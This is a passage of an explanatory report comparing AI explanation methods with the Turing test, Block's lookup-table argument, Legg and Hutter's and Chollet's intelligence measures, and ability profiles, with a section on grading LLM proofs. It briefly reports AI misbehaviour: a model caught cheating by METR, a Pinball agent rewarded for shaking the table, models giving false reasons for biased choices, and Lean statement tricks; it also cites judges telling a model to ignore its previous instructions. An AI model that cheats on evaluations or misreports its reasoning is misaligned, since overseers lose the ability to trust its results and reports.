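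Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, made the task harder by planting subtle errors in correct solutions to the 2025 problems. None of the 20 models they tested agreed with the two experts as well as the experts agreed with each other. The experts gave the same grade only 58% of the time, although 85% of their grades were within a point of each other. The test has only 48 solutions, but partial credit for a damaged proof is clearly hard to judge.

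Graders also use different standards. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) counts a proof as correct if it would earn at least 5 of 7 points, whereas *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) gives a proof 0 if any step the argument depends on is unproved. The first rule would allow many of the harmless slips in the 24 physics solutions. Proof scores are therefore comparable only if the graders used the same rule.

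### What a machine-checked proof settles

A formal proof removes the need for a grader's judgement. The author writes the theorem and the proof in a language such as Lean, and a program checks that every step follows from the rules of logic and earlier results. The polish of the writing doesn't affect the result, and the check fails if a step is missing.

The check shows that the proof is valid, even if the model recalled it, found it by trial and error, or described its method falsely. That is enough for a mathematician who wants the theorem. The check doesn't show how the model would do on a different problem, which a test score should help to predict. But nobody has to rely on that prediction if the program also checks each new proof.

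The program can't check whether the formal statement matches what its author meant. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because those can't be negative. Someone who forgets this can end up with a valid proof of a different claim. In MathArena's Lean test, a language model translates statements from research papers and a human expert checks the translations. Another program checks that the model being tested has not used a trick of the Lean language to change the statement's meaning.

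GPT-5.5 proved seven of those 41 statements (17.1%). It scored 74.1% on research questions that ask only for a final answer. The two tests use different problems, and a single Lean proof can take thousands of lines, so the gap doesn't mean that most of its final answers lacked a valid argument.

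## Explanations compared with the Turing test and other measures of intelligence

In the introduction to their 2019 paper, Lapuschkin and colleagues write that explaining a classifier's decisions can be a "complement or practical alternative" to a Turing test or to theoretical measures of machine intelligence, because explanations are easy to interpret, take little computation and are informative after a few examples. They did not test this claim. The horse classifier and the Atari agents could not have taken a Turing test because they could not hold a conversation, and the researchers applied no other measure of intelligence to them. In the closing discussion, they suggest only that their work might enrich the debate about whether machines are intelligent.

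Explanations complement the Turing test and other measures of intelligence if they reveal something those measures miss. Calling them an alternative is a much stronger claim, because they would then have to assess what those measures were designed to assess.

### Turing's imitation game

Alan Turing proposed his test in 1950, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He thought the question "Can machines think?" was "too meaningless to deserve discussion", which *Understanding Is a Process* attributes partly to the difficulty of defining thinking. He replaced the question with a game in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a man and a woman and has to work out which is the woman, while the man tries to mislead. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before.

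Turing predicted that around the year 2000, an average interrogator questioning a machine would have at most a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that the pass mark people often quote, five minutes and 70%, comes from this separate prediction.

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026; first released in 2025) reports the best-known recent attempt. The judges, 126 psychology students and 158 people recruited online, held two text conversations side by side for five minutes, one with a person and one with an AI system, and then had to choose the person. Some models received only background information and a short instruction to convince the judge that they were human. Others also received the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot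 from the 1960s, served as a check that the judges were paying attention.

Jones and Bergen then repeated the test with 205 new participants and 15-minute conversations, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. Dolan (2026) reports the results in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*.

| System | Persona | Judges took it for the human, 5 minutes | Judges took it for the human, 15 minutes |
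|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% | – |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% | – |
| GPT-5 | Yes | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 38% | – |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% | – |
| ELIZA | – | 23% | 17% |

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's score without changing the model. Without it, neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-4o did significantly better than ELIZA, although both can write programs and solve equations and ELIZA can't. A measure of intelligence should not put these models so close to ELIZA. One could reply that the models already had the ability and needed to be told how to use it, and Bergen told Dolan something similar.

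The 73% is also too high for a perfect imitation, which would score 50%. Judges chose the person only 27% of the time, so reversing every verdict would have given the right answer in 73% of the games. The judges must have noticed some difference between the two and misread it.

Results vary widely in two-person versions of the test, in which the judge talks to one partner and decides whether it is human. Jones and Bergen cite a study in which judges took GPT-4o for a human 77% of the time and GPT-4 54% of the time, when both models used a persona. *Who are you?* cites a game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes. Players were right 68% of the time overall and 60% when the partner was a bot.

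### What the judges went by

Jones and Bergen recommend the Turing test for much the same reason that Lapuschkin and colleagues recommend explanations. A high score on a fixed benchmark may come from memorisation or shortcuts, whereas a judge can ask anything and follow up on a weak answer. But their judges made small talk in 61% of the games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Their most common reasons for a verdict concerned writing style, such as a typo. Judges were most often right when they typed something strange or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions.

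Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran a three-party test in Finnish. They had expected the model, ChatGPT 5.2, to fail because its training data contains less Finnish than English and everyday Finnish differs a lot from written Finnish. The model wrote its own persona instructions from a description of the experiment. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the person, 16 chose the model and 3 were undecided.

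Segersven and Henttonen count this as a pass because the result did not differ significantly from chance. That rule makes the test easy to pass in a small study. With 36 games, the uncertainty is wide enough that judges in general might be right twice as often as they are wrong.

The judges' reasons are more informative. Segersven and Henttonen scored each kind of reason by subtracting wrong verdicts from right ones and dividing by the total, including undecided verdicts. A score of 0 means chance, and verdicts based on language scored −0.35. Judges typically took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a person, but the model also wrote colloquial Finnish. So the judges themselves relied on a spurious correlation, because casual language used to come from human authors and a language model can now produce it on request.

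Text that fools people can still contain traces of its origin. *Человечество провалило тест Тьюринга. Причём машины оказались умнее судей* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news article, describes a study in *Nature Human Behaviour* with 1,916 judges and 37 models. People who read finished conversations recognised only 47% of the machine's replies as artificial. In most of the tasks, fairly simple classifiers did much better than people. The study also found that a model's accuracy was only weakly related to how human it seemed, since a model can be right in an unusual way or make the same mistakes as a person.

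The Turing test's main advantage for detecting a Clever Hans predictor is that the judge chooses the questions. A judge who showed the horse classifier a car with a copyright tag would have exposed its reliance on the tag. But the judge would first have to think of the tag, and ordinary testers face the same difficulty.

### Block's machine that looks up its replies

The philosopher Ned Block argued in 1981 that no test of this kind could be enough, even with perfect judges. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, begins by improving the definition he wants to attack, so that it no longer depends on whom a machine happens to fool. His argument runs as follows:

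1. Suppose that intelligence, at least in conversation, is the capacity to reply sensibly to anything anyone might say.
2. Only finitely many conversations fit into an hour of typing. A very large team with unlimited time could in principle write down every one in which the second speaker's replies are sensible.
3. A machine stores this list. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. It then searches for conversations that begin with everything typed so far, and continues in this way.
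4. The machine can reply sensibly to anything for an hour, but it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, someone on the team thought of that pun.
5. The capacity to reply sensibly is therefore not sufficient for intelligence. Whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

The obvious objection is that nobody could build this machine. Block does the calculation himself. If there are $10^{15}$ meaningful sentences of 20 words, and an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, the number of possible conversations is

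$$(10^{15})^{100} = 10^{1500}$$

which is far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. A definition that counts a possible toaster as intelligent is wrong even if nobody ever builds the toaster.

This works against the definition, but the objection is right about evidence. Since the full table can't exist, a real machine that gets through a long and open conversation must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations, so passing is still evidence of some more flexible ability. Block limits this point too, because real people get bored, misread questions and ramble, and a machine with a modest stock of replies and some tricks like ELIZA's might do as well as most of them. Language models can also recall some answers from training and work out others,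 as the coding benchmarks showed, and a correct answer alone isn't enough to tell which happened.

Another objection is that the table works only if its makers know how long the test will last. Block answers that people have a limit too, since few could sustain a ninety-year conversation.

The most serious reply is that we judge one another by behaviour. Nobody inspects a colleague's brain before deciding that she thinks, and Turing wrote that people usually follow a polite convention that everyone thinks. Block agrees that behaviour is our normal evidence, but argues that we stop relying on it when we learn where it came from. He imagines a man who plays brilliantly against two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves in the game against the other. Once we know this, his games are no longer evidence that he can play chess. The example seems right, and it resembles the case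 of Clever Hans, whose correct answers came from the questioner.

*Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes the conclusion in another way, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. Anyone who takes this view has to name some difference in behaviour, which is hard because Block stipulated that every reply within the hour is sensible.

Block does not require a machine to think as people do. If Martians talked, traded and made films as we do, but their psychology worked on other principles, he would still call them intelligent. He rules out certain processes without prescribing one. Similarly, a person can check whether a classifier uses a copyright tag to recognise horses without prescribing how it should recognise them, since there may be many acceptable ways to do so.

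The argument supports the claim that explanations can complement behavioural tests, because information about how a system produces its behaviour can overturn a conclusion drawn from perfect behaviour. But a heatmap wouldn't necessarily provide the right information. Block's machine uses every sentence typed so far to find its next line, so a faithful heatmap could spread relevance over the whole conversation, and a reader might conclude that the machine was listening attentively. To expose the machine, an explanation would have to show how it uses those sentences, which a heatmap doesn't do.

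### Legg and Hutter's average reward

Some researchers have tried to define machine intelligence without human judges. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define it as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that sends an agent observations and rewards in response to its actions, such as a game or a maze. The intelligence of an agent $\pi$ is

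$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $E$ is the set of all computable environments, and $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect in environment $\mu$, scaled to at most 1. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so simpler environments count for more. Environments with programs of 3, 5 and 10 bits have weights of 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. An agent with expected rewards of 0.5, 0.8 and 1 in these three would score about 0.0625 + 0.025 + 0.001 = 0.0885 from them.

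In a sense, the measure penalises Clever Hans strategies, because its sum includes environments where a copyright tag accompanies horses and others where it doesn't. An agent that kept following the tag in all of them would lose reward, while one that noticed the change and adapted would not.

But the measure would hardly distinguish the two invented horse classifiers from the beginning of this report, Model V, which uses the animal, and Model S, which uses the tag when there is one. Neither can learn anything new, so both would earn very little reward in almost every environment. The difference between them is the only thing a buyer needs to know, but it would barely affect their total scores. The measure also counts only reward, so the Pinball agent would get full credit for shaking the table.

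Nobody can compute the measure either, because there are infinitely many environments and no general procedure can find the shortest program for each. Researchers can only approximate it with a sample of environments, which may leave out the ones that would expose a shortcut. Explanations are more practical.

### Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency

François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, objects to measuring skill alone, because a developer can buy skill with more training data or by building in knowledge of the task. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at new tasks. Leaving out several weights, his formula amounts to

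$$I \approx \text{average over tasks of}\;\; \text{skill} \times \frac{GD}{P + E}$$

where $P$ is the relevant knowledge the system started with, $E$ is the experience it received, and $GD$ is the generalisation difficulty. If two systems reach the same skill, the one that needed less knowledge and experience is more intelligent.

Generalisation difficulty is the part that matters most for Clever Hans predictors. It measures how much of the solution to the test was missing from the best solution to the training tasks:

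$$GD = \frac{H(\text{test solution} \mid \text{training solution})}{H(\text{test solution})}$$

$H$ is again the length of the shortest program. Suppose the shortest program for the test takes 100 bits, and 40 bits must be added to the best training program to solve the test. The generalisation difficulty is then 40/100, or 0.4. If the test poses only the same kind of problem as the training, nothing needs to be added and the difficulty is 0.

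A random split of one collection into training and test pictures is close to that second case. Chollet's formula would therefore give almost no credit for the horse classifier's 80%, whatever strategy produced it. That is a sensible warning about such scores, but it applies equally to V and S. Telling them apart would require testing them on pictures of horses without tags, where the best training solution is no longer enough.

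The definition also depends on quantities that nobody can compute exactly, so researchers use tests such as ARC that give every solver the same few demonstrations. Beger and colleagues found that a model can still earn points on these puzzles with an unintended rule.

### Ability profiles instead of a look inside

José Hernández-Orallo studies how to measure intelligence in people, animals and machines. His commentary on the 2019 study, *Gazing into Clever Hans machines* (Hernández-Orallo, 2019), compares the new explanation tools to the way people infer one another's intentions from their gaze. The comparison suits heatmaps well, including their main weakness. Someone who watches a chess player's eyes learns which pieces she is considering, but not what she plans to do with them. Similarly, a heatmap shows which parts of an input influenced a model's output, but not how the model used them.

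Hernández-Orallo's later work with Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), goes beyond raw accuracy in a different way, without access to the model's internals. It uses 18 scales for what a question demands, such as different kinds of reasoning or knowledge, and has a language model rate thousands of benchmark questions on each. It then examines how a model's success falls as a demand rises. The model's ability on a scale is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time, the same idea as METR's time horizon for coding agents. The abilities on all the scales make up the model's profile.

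Suppose two models both answer 70% of the questions on a test, but one fails mostly on questions that need specialist knowledge and the other on questions that need a long chain of reasoning. Their profiles show this difference, which accuracy hides, and indicate that the first model is the better choice for a logic puzzle and the second for a legal database. In the study, predictions based on the rated demands were better than those of methods that learned directly from the text of the questions, especially on new tasks and benchmarks.

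A profile could also raise suspicion about a shortcut. A model that really recognises horses should do worse when the horse is small, distant or half hidden, so a classifier that finds these horses as easily as the obvious ones may be relying on something else. This works only if somebody has rated the difficulty of the pictures and the tags appear on difficult ones, because success on easy pictures would look normal. Even a clear anomaly would not show where the shortcut was, whereas the heatmap pointed to the bottom left corner.

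Profiles have an advantage for a company that can use a model only through the internet, because LRP requires the network's weights. Profiles can also cover thousands of questions, whereas a heatmap explains one decision.

### Which question an explanation answers

The user of a horse detector wants to know whether its strategy is acceptable for finding horses. An explanation can help answer that if someone confirms it by changing the suspected feature and decides which features the model may use. The other measures don't address this question directly. A Turing test compares a machine with a person, Legg and Hutter add up rewards, and Chollet measures how quickly a system learns.

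How general a system is and whether its strategies are valid are separate questions. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo et al., 2021) treats generality as broad success up to some level of difficulty, so a fully general system would solve every task below that level, whatever the subject. Measuring generality therefore requires many different tasks. A pocket calculator has a valid strategy for addition, and its designer can explain every step, but this is no evidence that it could learn to recognise a horse. Generality doesn't guarantee valid strategies either. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating, even though the model could do a far wider range of work than the horse classifier.

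The word "complement" is therefore justified. "Practical alternative" is too strong as a claim about measuring intelligence. It is justified only for someone who does not need to measure intelligence, such as a hospital that wants a reliable pneumonia detector. Lapuschkin and colleagues may have meant it in this sense, since most of their paper concerns whether models are fit for use.

People would also do badly if intelligence required a true account of one's own reasons. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when asked. The language models that favoured option A and gave other reasons for their answers behaved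 similarly. A machine that invented plausible reasons for its choices would not do worse in a Turing test, and might seem more human.

This objection applies to what a system says about itself, but not to a heatmap, which a researcher computes from the network, or to an experiment that adds a tag to a picture. Nisbett and Wilson could detect the effect of position without relying on the shoppers' explanations because the stockings differed in nothing else.
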